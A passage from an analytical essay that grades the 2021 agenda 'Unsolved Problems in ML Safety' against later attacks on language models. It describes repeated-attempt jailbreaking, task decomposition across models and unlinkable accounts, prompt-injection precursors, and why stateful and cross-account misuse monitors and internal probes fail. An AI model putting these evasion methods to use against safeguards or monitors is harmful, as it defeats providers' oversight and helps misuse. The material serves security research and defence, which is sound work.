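If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, that is about 63%. A safeguard ten times as good, with p = 0.01%, cuts the chance to about 10%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by making 10,000 attempts. The defender could keep the chance at about 1% either by lowering p to 0.001% and allowing 1,000 attempts, or by leaving p at 0.1% and stopping the attacker after ten. A limit on attempts can therefore protect as well as a much better safeguard, as long as the attacker can't open another account.

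Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose half of an attacker's requests can never succeed and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts at each request only 43% of the requests have succeeded, and no number of attempts can raise this above 50%. Attempts also affect one another. Later attempts are more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from failures, and less likely if the provider notices the attempts and patches the weakness.

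Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models 159 harmful requests repeatedly, varying the form of each request every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 varied attempts, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% within 10,000. If Sonnet had answered each attempt with an independent probability of 0.6%, nearly all the requests would have succeeded within 10,000 attempts, though the comparison is rough because the single attempts used unaltered requests. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

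Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of attempts N roughly as −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are fitted values. For text, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the curve's shape. Each request follows the simple formula, but the average climbs slowly because p varies widely between requests and is tiny for many of them. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, although most of its experiments added noise inside a model instead of changing the text. A defender can use such a curve to estimate how often an attacker might succeed with more attempts, but extending it far beyond the data would be risky.

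The measured success rate also depends on how researchers decide whether an attack worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate fell to 50% when another model graded the answers, and to about 42% in an informal review by hand. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that attacks on language models are harder to evaluate than attacks on classifiers, where wrong labels are easy to count. People can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful, and researchers have no agreed limit on what an attacker may try.

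A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's 8.5% success rate for agent attacks on GPT-6 Astra is for 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 0.6% chance of working, and at least one of 100 attempts would work about 45% of the time. The real rate for 100 attempts would be lower if some scenarios are much harder than others, and might be higher if attackers learned as they went.

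### The search that the agenda had in mind

The remark about limited queries in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* comes from research on classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to misclassify a particular picture, but can see only the labels it returns, learns very little from each label. The attacker therefore has to test thousands of nearly identical pictures to find where the label changes.

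The agenda cites *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), which proposed keeping a record of past queries to catch attackers while they are still searching for an input that fools the model. Earlier defences had judged each input by itself.

In their design, a neural network E turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. For each new query x, the defender finds the same user's 50 most similar earlier queries, x₁ to x₅₀, and computes the average distance:

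d(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖

If d(x) is below a threshold, the defender raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger a false alarm.

The researchers assumed that the provider would close an account after each alarm, so they counted how many accounts an attacker would lose. Two standard attacks set off an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms per successfully altered picture. They then tried adaptive attacks, and the best of these still set off 97. They estimated that an attacker who avoided every alarm would have to pay about $1,500 for one picture, compared with $20 without the defence.

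The defence assumes that the attacker wants the classifier to get a particular picture wrong. An attacker who will accept any mistake can send unrelated pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This classifier was right 92% of the time, so that would take about 13 pictures on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their defence could not stop this simplest form of repeated attack.

Variations on one harmful request to a language model resemble one another, at least in meaning, so a defender could adapt the 2019 idea to catch them. Decomposition is harder to catch this way because the pieces of a task may have little in common, and each may look like an ordinary customer's request.

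### Harmless answers that add up

Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, later helped demonstrate a form of decomposition that uses more than one model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies but lacks skill. They gave the capable model only harmless work and the weaker one the rest. When the task was to write code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. The code was judged by GPT-4 rather than by security experts, but small judging errors could not explain so large a gap.

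A developer that tested only its own model would have missed this attack, because Opus never had to produce anything harmful. Training a model to refuse more reliably would not help unless the model also refused ordinary programming requests.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this threat, built from questions that weak models couldn't answer and that safer, stronger models refused. Of 4,800 candidate questions, 50 on biology met these requirements, along with some on computer security. Asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions, mainly because it refused. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

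Real attackers already split up tasks. Brown and colleagues describe an OpenAI threat report on people who applied for jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment. A request for a cover letter is ordinary, so the provider had to look at many sequences of requests to recognise the fraud.

Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. Attackers used the company's coding agent against thirty targets around the world, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

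### Watching one user, then many

The 2025 benchmark also tested how well a defender could detect decomposition. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard filter, checking one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split-up questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

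Brown and colleagues then let the defender consider a user's history. Their system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model judge them together. This raised Llama-3-70B's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama Guard's only from 0.76 to 0.79. Every detector raised many more false alarms when attackers mixed their requests with a lot of harmless ones.

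A user's history helps only if the provider can connect all the requests to that user. The 2026 monitor was designed to detect attackers who use several accounts. It gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other customers. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

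The researchers tested the new monitor on hacking exercises in which one model, gpt-oss-120b, divided the work among agents that did not know the work's purpose. The model solved none of the exercises alone but solved between 37% and 40% with help from agents based on GPT-5.2. The table compares the new monitor with a standard one that reads each conversation separately. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

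| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading across accounts clearly helped, but both monitors did worse when there was more harmless traffic, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them from attackers. A monitor that wrongly refused 2.4% of the harmless conversations would refuse about 24,000 a day. Even if it also refused all 100 from attackers, they would make up only about 0.4% of the conversations it refused.

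The monitor also caught repetition, which its designers had not expected. Six people with full knowledge of how it worked spent two months attacking it, and they tended to reuse variants of a jailbreak in new sessions and under new user names. The monitor therefore received several versions of the same attempt. This supports the 2019 idea that attackers can be detected by the similarity of their queries.

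All of these defences reduce customers' privacy. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing customers' queries for longer than necessary could endanger their privacy, and stored shortened descriptions of the pictures partly for that reason. A monitor that works across accounts reduces privacy further, because it has to keep conversations and compare those of unconnected customers.

### When ordinary customers ask for the same thing

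Attackers are hardest for a monitor to detect when their requests are the same as those of honest customers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can also open accounts that the provider can't connect. Even if the provider recognises what each request is for, it might not know who will combine the answers.

Suppose a task needs three pieces of code, and that ten honest customers ask for each piece. To be sure of withholding one piece from the attacker, the provider must refuse all eleven requests for it, ten of which are honest. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the attacker makes one attempt and nothing about the accounts helps to tell the requests apart, the lowest attack success rate that any defender can achieve is

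max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the average number of honest requests the defender blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In the example D is 10, so blocking five honest requests on average halves the attacker's chance.

To test this, they built 91 programming tasks that language models refuse and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. D was 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. According to the formula, if a defender is willing to block at most 1% of the harmless requests, the attacker succeeds about 94% of the time.

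Practical defences did no better. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defence, and allowed each to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same code and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. Against the policies that stayed within the limits, attacks on unfamiliar kinds of task succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

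A defender can do much better if honest customers return in recognisable groups while the attacker uses new accounts. An ideal defender could then stop every attack limited to a single attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of harmless requests. But repeated attempts make decomposition harder to stop. Under the same policy, the attack success rate rose to 37% with two tries and 92% with sixteen. In another test, attackers who learned from which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who did not adapt.

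This is consistent with the better results for the 2026 monitor. Most of the harmless traffic in that study was ordinary coding and web work, so the pieces of an attack shared something unusual. Sun and colleagues removed that advantage by matching each piece with honest requests for the same code. They do not know how often real traffic looks like this, and their tasks were synthetic.

They conclude that a provider needs information beyond the requests themselves. It could verify customers' identities, charge for new accounts or limit what customers can do with the answers. Strict identity checks would make it harder to run many accounts, but would also shut out people without the right documents and reduce everyone's privacy.

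### A grade for each threat

The passages in the agenda that come closest to describing repetition are in its subsection on adversarial robustness, and those that come closest to describing decomposition are mostly in its subsection on anomaly detection.

| Part | Closest wording on repetition | Closest wording on decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Adversaries", in no particular position | "Malicious users" of a system |
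| Goal | A wrong answer from a classifier | Weapons research, cyberattacks or social manipulation |
| Access | Inputs and outputs only | Inputs and outputs, in the robustness subsection |
| Permitted actions | Sending inputs and receiving the outputs | None beyond "novel strategies" |
| Budget | A limited number of queries | None |

Attacks by repetition get the grade "covered". One subsection of the agenda describes the attacker's access and permitted actions, and arguably allows enough queries. Its word "limited" suggests few queries, and repetition may take thousands, but the attacks in the 2019 paper that the agenda cites also took thousands. The grade would be the same even if the agenda did not allow that many.

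The agenda's wording is broad enough to cover both repeating a request and searching for the point where a label changes. A stricter scorer could count only searching and rate the agenda "adjacent", because a searcher uses each answer to choose the next query, while someone who repeats a request may just be hoping that one attempt works. But that narrower meaning comes from the cited paper, which also discusses an attacker who tries pictures at random.

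Decomposition is rated "adjacent" because the agenda describes malicious users and what they might want, but never suggests that they could divide a task into harmless requests. The phrase "novel strategies" doesn't count as describing an action because it rules nothing out.

The hope expressed in the agenda, that developers could defend a private model against attackers with a limited number of queries, has a mixed record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41% of harmful requests within just 100 attempts at each, but the stateful detection mentioned in the agenda has proved useful against repeated attempts.

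For monitoring, the agenda recommended detectors that catch most misuse and raise few false alarms, so that the people who respond to alarms don't start ignoring them. Sun and colleagues found this combination unattainable when attackers can retry and use accounts that the provider can't connect. The agenda's advice was also based on the assumption that misuse would look unusual. An anomaly detector built on that advice could miss decomposition attacks because they use ordinary requests.

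## What had others foreseen by the end of 2021?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* didn't describe a stranger who plants instructions for a model in someone else's email, or a customer who splits a harmful task into harmless requests. Hendrycks and his coauthors would deserve little blame if nobody could have described such attackers in 2021, but by that December other researchers had published descriptions of parts of most of the later threats. One of the agenda's own authors had demonstrated an attack closely resembling hidden instructions five years earlier.

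### Starting from what attackers can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on adversarial examples studied an unrealistic kind of attacker. They examined well over fifty papers about defending models against small changes to their inputs. In nearly all of them, the attacker started with a randomly chosen input and could change it only up to a set limit. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found none. In the popular example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign, an attacker who wants a crash could knock the sign over instead.

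"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) proposed that researchers start from a real system and ask what its attackers can do. It sorted attackers into five classes by how freely they can choose an input.

| Constraint | What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
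| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Giving orders to a voice assistant through a television advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| No constraint | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The voice assistant is the most striking example in hindsight. An attacker makes a recording that sounds innocent but that a device such as Amazon's Echo interprets as a command to buy something or unlock a security system. As with Maria's email assistant, the attacker never has to touch the device, and the victim is the owner, whose authority the device uses. The main difference is that the Echo picks up the recording unprompted, whereas Maria asks her assistant to read her mail.

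Carlini and others had demonstrated hidden voice commands in 2016. Gilmer and colleagues cite that work and thank Carlini for comments on their own paper. Carlini also co-wrote the 2021 agenda, so at least one of its authors knew this kind of attack well.

Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which an attacker keeps sending ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences against small changes to an image made this attack easier because they made the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. People were already doing something similar for fun with an app that judged whether a photograph showed a hot dog. They fooled it with, among other things, a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

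To simulate an attacker who makes slightly more effort, the researchers took the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits and drew a line across each digit at a random angle. It took a median of six queries to find a mistake. They concluded that an attacker who applies random changes will succeed "given enough attempts", and pointed out that a social media site might ban the attacker after the first attempt. Hughes and colleagues measured much the same attack on language models six years later.

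### Making a model work for the attacker

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who wants a model to do a different task, rather than make a mistake at its own. They used six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In one test, they assigned existing labels to numbers in advance, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then placed a small picture of white squares inside a frame of pixels calculated to make the network count them. Each network counted the squares correctly in at least 97.6% of 100,000 pictures.

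The same frame worked for every picture, so it acted as a program. It could do this because a frame can change how a real network processes the picture. If the model computed only a weighted sum, its output for a picture x and a frame θ would be v·x + w·θ, where v and w are weights. The frame would then add the same amount whatever the picture showed, so it could only push the model towards one answer.

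Training on adversarial examples, a standard defence, hardly helped. A network reprogrammed to read handwritten digits was 97.52% accurate with that training and 97.53% accurate without it. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the defence prepares a model for small changes that cause specific mistakes, while their frame could be large and was meant to make the model do a different task. Later that year, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the idea to text classifiers and to attackers who can see only a model's outputs.

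In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers might turn AI assistants "into spies or spam bots", or use a company's model for tasks that violate the company's ethical principles. Qi and colleagues built something close to the second threat in 2023, using an altered picture to make a model break its provider's rules. Elsayed and colleagues also wrote that an attacker typically can't alter the model itself. Open models and fine-tuning services later undermined that assumption.

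In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings of tokens that mislead a language model whatever text surrounds them. One string of six tokens made a small version of GPT-2 write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. It also worked 58% of the time on a version three times as large, which they had not used in the search. GPT-2 had no safeguards to defeat, so this was not a jailbreak, but the same kind of search can be used to find one.

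The experiment on question answering more closely resembles an attack with hidden instructions. Search engines and home assistants used models that find the answer to a question in a given paragraph. According to the paper, an adversary could attack these models "by modifying a web page". The researchers inserted strings containing a false answer into every paragraph in a standard test. The model they targeted gave that exact answer to 48.3% of "who" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. On three other models, the same strings worked between 4.2% and 49.7% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question.

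The attacker is in the same position as in Greshake and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat. But the models of 2019 could only pick out an answer, so the attacker could make them give a false one but not send a file.

### The apple and the iPod

In early 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined its internal workings that March. Alec Radford, one of the team, had noticed that CLIP was learning to read and suggested using written words to attack it. When the researchers stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo Australia, it was more confident in that answer than it had been about the unlabelled apple.

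The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes similar cases, including a poodle that CLIP classified as a piggy bank when the picture contained several dollar signs. Chelsea Voss, another member of the team, confirmed the effect in systematic tests and found examples "in the wild".

The words worked on CLIP because it could read them, as in later attacks with readable text. But CLIP could only choose among labels, so the words could change its answer, not make it follow instructions.

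### Stanford's report on foundation models

Six weeks before the agenda, more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a survey of the models that were replacing specialised ones. They used the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Security and privacy take up about three of the survey's roughly 160 pages, not counting references.

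The security section compares a foundation model to an operating system. Many applications depend on the model, so all of them can inherit its flaws as well as any strong defences. The section covers poisoned data, stolen models and inputs designed to waste a provider's computing power. It also cites the GPT-2 triggers and adversarial reprogramming.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" warns that "multimodality may increase the attack surface" because attackers can exploit inconsistencies between kinds of input. Its main example is an apple that a model classified as an iPod because it had a label reading "iPod" stuck to it. It also warns that someone might evade face recognition by wearing clothes with words on them, and that a self-driving car might mistake the word "green" on a billboard for a green light. These warnings anticipated the later attacks using images better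 than the agenda's remark about several sensors, which treats extra inputs only as a help to the defender.

The section also discusses "function creep", in which people use a model for something its developer never intended. CLIP's documentation ruled out facial recognition as a use, but anyone could adapt the model for it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers may find it hard to constrain harmful uses, or even to foresee them.

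They also discuss OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Customers had to upload their data to fine-tune GPT-3, and they worry about the privacy of that data. Here the customer is a possible victim, whereas in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments the customer was the attacker.

A separate section covers misuse, which the report defines as using a model's intended abilities to cause harm. It predicts that models will make propaganda and harassment cheaper, and compares their use with a Russian operation that paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article. It also predicts that most people who misuse models will rely on systems run by larger companies, and that these companies will need to detect such users. It does not describe how those users might get past a safeguard.

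The report's section on AI safety comes close to identifying one reason jailbreaks are hard to rule out. GPT-3 became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers, and small changes in wording could have large effects on other tasks. The report says it is hard to be sure that a model can't do a given task, because nobody can try every prompt. Repeated attack attempts exploit this sensitivity to wording, though the report presents it as a problem for testers.

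Stanford's researchers revised the report in 2022, and copies containing a citation from that year are in circulation. But the passages on images and function creep were very probably in the original version, because they cite nothing later than 2021 and a footnote gives 30 June 2021 as the date CLIP's documentation was accessed.

### Extremist text and a catalogue of attacks

In 2019 researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist texts. They found that extremists could use the resulting models to produce propaganda. This is the closest early precedent for harmful fine-tuning, except that GPT-2 would already continue almost any text, so there was no safeguard to remove.

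Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, of the same institute, tested the next model, GPT-3, in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020). It could imitate extremist writing from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. They thought OpenAI's controls on access were strong, and worried more that someone would build a similar model without such controls. Open-weight models later made that concern much more pressing.

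In October 2020 MITRE, an American nonprofit known for its catalogue of hackers' techniques, joined Microsoft and other organisations in publishing the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The matrix arranged attacks on machine learning, including evasion, poisoning and model theft, by the stages of an intrusion. One of its case studies covered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse in 2016. Tay was an early case of strangers changing a deployed language system just by writing to it, although they did so by corrupting what it learned.

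### What Steinhardt expected

Steinhardt replied to the Stanford report in October 2021, a few weeks after the agenda came out, with a commentary of under a thousand words titled *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. Steinhardt praised the report for recognising that new abilities emerge as models grow and that many applications depend on the same few models, but complained that it had not followed these ideas to their conclusions.

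Steinhardt estimated that a new ability takes between six months and five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic had appeared with a thirtyfold increase in model size. If a model suddenly became good at hacking, people could misuse it before anyone had prepared. Steinhardt also expected models to become deceptive as they got better at planning, and advised thinking a decade ahead.

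The warning about hacking has held up well, since hackers used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. But the commentary mentions none of the threats scored here. It covers dangers that come from a model's capabilities or the goals it acquires, and doesn't discuss people attacking a model to get past a safeguard. It refers readers to the agenda for technical work, so it isn't independent evidence of what the field expected. It does suggest that limited space wasn't the only reason for the agenda's gaps, at least for Steinhardt, who could choose any examples for the commentary a few weeks later and didn't include these threats.

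### The same grades for other documents

The table shows how three documents that discuss risks broadly score under the rules used for the agenda. As before, the two kinds of image attack are scored separately, as are the two kinds of attack that use many queries.

| Threat | Gilmer and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues | Steinhardt | 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Absent | Adjacent | Absent | Adjacent |
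| Altered pictures | Covered | Adjacent | Absent | Covered |
| Readable words in pictures | Adjacent | Covered | Absent | Adjacent |
| Hidden instructions | Covered | Adjacent | Absent | Adjacent |
| Repeated requests | Named | Adjacent | Absent | Covered |
| Split-up tasks | Adjacent | Adjacent | Absent | Adjacent |

The paper by Gilmer and colleagues is the only one rated "named". One subsection describes an unskilled website user who can only send inputs, changes them at random and succeeds after enough attempts. This description specifies the attacker's identity, access, permitted actions and budget. The goal differs from a jailbreaker's, since this user wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter rather than obtain a forbidden answer.

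Their grade for hidden instructions could be higher. The voice assistant scenario specifies the attacker's identity, goal and permitted actions. I gave no credit for access because the recording reaches the device through the microphone its owner uses for commands. A scorer who treats a voicemail as outside material, like an email, would count four parts and grade it "named".

The Stanford report's "adjacent" rating for fine-tuning is also debatable. Its passage on function creep describes people adapting a finished model for a use the developer ruled out, which is closer to the later threat than the hacker in the agenda is. But the only barrier to adapting CLIP, the passage's example, was a sentence in its documentation. Adapting the model gave it a new use but didn't remove any refusals, so I judged the passage as strictly as the agenda's.

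An "adjacent" rating for split-up tasks means little, because a document can get one just by mentioning a user who sends inputs and sees outputs. None of the works discussed here describes an attacker who divides a harmful task into innocent requests, so this is the agenda's most excusable omission.

### Looking for hits in old papers

Anyone who searches old papers for a known threat will tend to find it. Gilmer and colleagues devised eight scenarios, and the one about a voice assistant stands out only because of what happened later. They wrote that to make it interesting, they had to make extra assumptions about the device "that might not hold in practice". A reader in 2018 would have had better reason to work on spam or malware, where real attackers were already active.

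Longer documents are also more likely to match a later threat by luck. Suppose each warning has a 5% chance of doing so. A document with ten independent warnings has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one match, and a document with a hundred has a 99.4% chance. The table leaves out catalogues such as MITRE's because they would do well on this measure even if their compilers had no foresight.

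The scoring rules limit this advantage by requiring the parts to appear together in one passage. The Stanford report gets only one "covered" despite its length. A longer document still has an advantage, because it has more passages in which the parts might appear together. The rules also put a short piece like Steinhardt's at a disadvantage. Its six "absent" grades are better evidence of what came to mind first than of everything Steinhardt knew.

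How much this matters depends on the claim. One clear example is enough to show that someone could have thought of an attack by 2021, however long the example took to find. The voice assistant and the altered web page are such examples for hidden instructions, the apple is one for words in pictures, and the GPT-2 experiments come close for fine-tuning.

The same examples can't show that other researchers forecast better than the agenda did, because taking the best grade in each row of the table combines many people's good guesses and ignores their misses. Nobody in 2021 knew which guesses to combine. A fairer comparison uses a document that a reader would have chosen at the time, without knowing the outcome. The Stanford report is the natural choice because it was a broad survey of the same technology from the same summer. The agenda did better than the Stanford report on altered pictures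 and repeated requests, worse on readable words in pictures, and the same on the other three.

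## Has preparing for unforeseen attacks worked?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* could have helped people prepare for attacks it did not name. It advised researchers to study attacks that nobody had specified and to develop defences that change as attackers change. Experiments can test whether this advice works, although it does not count as a prediction.

### Training on some attacks and testing on others

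Researchers can simulate unforeseen attacks by training a model to resist some existing attacks and testing it on others that they held back from training.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt helped build a test of this kind two years before the agenda. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 image classifiers against various attacks. They held back six attacks for their main score, including ones that warp a picture or cover it with artificial fog or snow. A program chose the details that would mislead the model most, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

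Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each model with one that had trained against the attack in question. For an attack A, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

where ε₁ to ε₆ are six strengths of the attack, Acc is the tested model's accuracy, and ATA is the best accuracy the researchers could get by training against A itself. If a model averages 30% accuracy under an attack and the specially trained model averages 60%, it scores 50. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one that knew the attack in advance.

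An ordinary model averaged 14.0 on the six held-back attacks. The best model trained only against small ℓ2 changes averaged 50.7, so preparing for one attack did help against others. But models trained against the same attack they were tested on scored above 80, often above 90. Training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

Preparing too much for one attack also did harm. The table shows the results as the researchers trained models against larger ℓ∞ changes, measured in steps of the 0 to 255 colour scale.

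| Largest change in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Between 4 and 16 steps, the models got better at resisting the attack used in training but worse at resisting the others. Their ordinary accuracy also fell, but that explains only part of their declining resistance to the other attacks. If the last column had fallen in proportion to ordinary accuracy after 4 steps, it would have ended at 35.7 instead of 31.8. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), warned that testing against a single type of distortion can give a false sense of security.

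In a later revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and introduced a new score, the average accuracy under eight of them. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 1.6%. Training it against ℓ2 changes raised the score to 13.9% but cut its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.1% to 56.1%. The best model, DINOv2, scored 27.7%, with 86.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Its developers had trained it on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures, and not specifically to resist attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that general progress in computer vision had brought some protection against unforeseen attacks.

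Average accuracy across attacks overstates a model's robustness, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 was right 39.7% of the time under one of the eight attacks but only 0.3% under another. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a broader comparison of defences designed for several or unforeseen attacks, in which the best defence was right just 3.3% of the time under its worst attack.

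### Held-back attackers for language models

Testers of language models can hold back attackers, rather than distortions, from training. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. In a harder test, held-back attackers could read the model's answers and change tactics over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI considers promising evidence that its protection extends to unfamiliar attackers.

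OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the improvement because, at least in OpenAI's fixed set, attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

OpenAI also chose which attackers to hold back, and a stranger's methods may differ more from the training attacks than the held-back attackers' methods did. Its prompt injection results are weak evidence of this. OpenAI trained Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and Astra then resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in tests based on GPT-Red. In Gray Swan's outside test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. It would have been about 3% if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, the failure rate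 in the GPT-Red tests. The two tests used different scenarios, so unfamiliar attackers may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Defences inside the model

Users can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, so a defence that recognises particular prompts will always miss some. Some researchers have focused instead on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading and writing. If many different prompts produce similar numbers when the model begins a harmful answer, a defence that acts on those numbers might work whatever the prompt.

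One such method, representation rerouting, came out in 2024. It trains a model so that the internal states that would have led to a harmful answer no longer do. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Rapid Response* that it made models substantially more robust, but report that people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

A probe leaves the model as it is and only reads its internal state. In its simplest form it calculates

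p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of internal numbers, w and b are values learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed h, so a probe costs very little. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

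Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got through. The probe performed almost as well as a filter built from a whole language model, and the two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. But these were recorded attacks that nobody had designed to fool the probe.

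Adaptive attacks are a much harder test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that strong adaptive attacks defeated most of the published jailbreak and prompt injection defences tested. Defences in computer vision had fared similarly. Peng and colleagues quote a 2024 talk in which Carlini said that a decade of work and thousands of papers on the subject had produced "limited progress".

### Recovering quickly

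Dai and colleagues blame part of this poor record on how researchers define success. In the usual experiment the defender releases a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the attack works. A real defender can study the attack and update the model. They propose aiming for resilience, which requires a defence to

- keep resisting attacks that it has already met
- offer some resistance to a new attack
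- recover from the new attack within a short time, Δt
- stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

The definition allows a higher error rate when a new attack first appears than after time Δt has passed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had similarly called for defences that adapt during use. Dai and colleagues set out the goal but did not test a way of reaching it.

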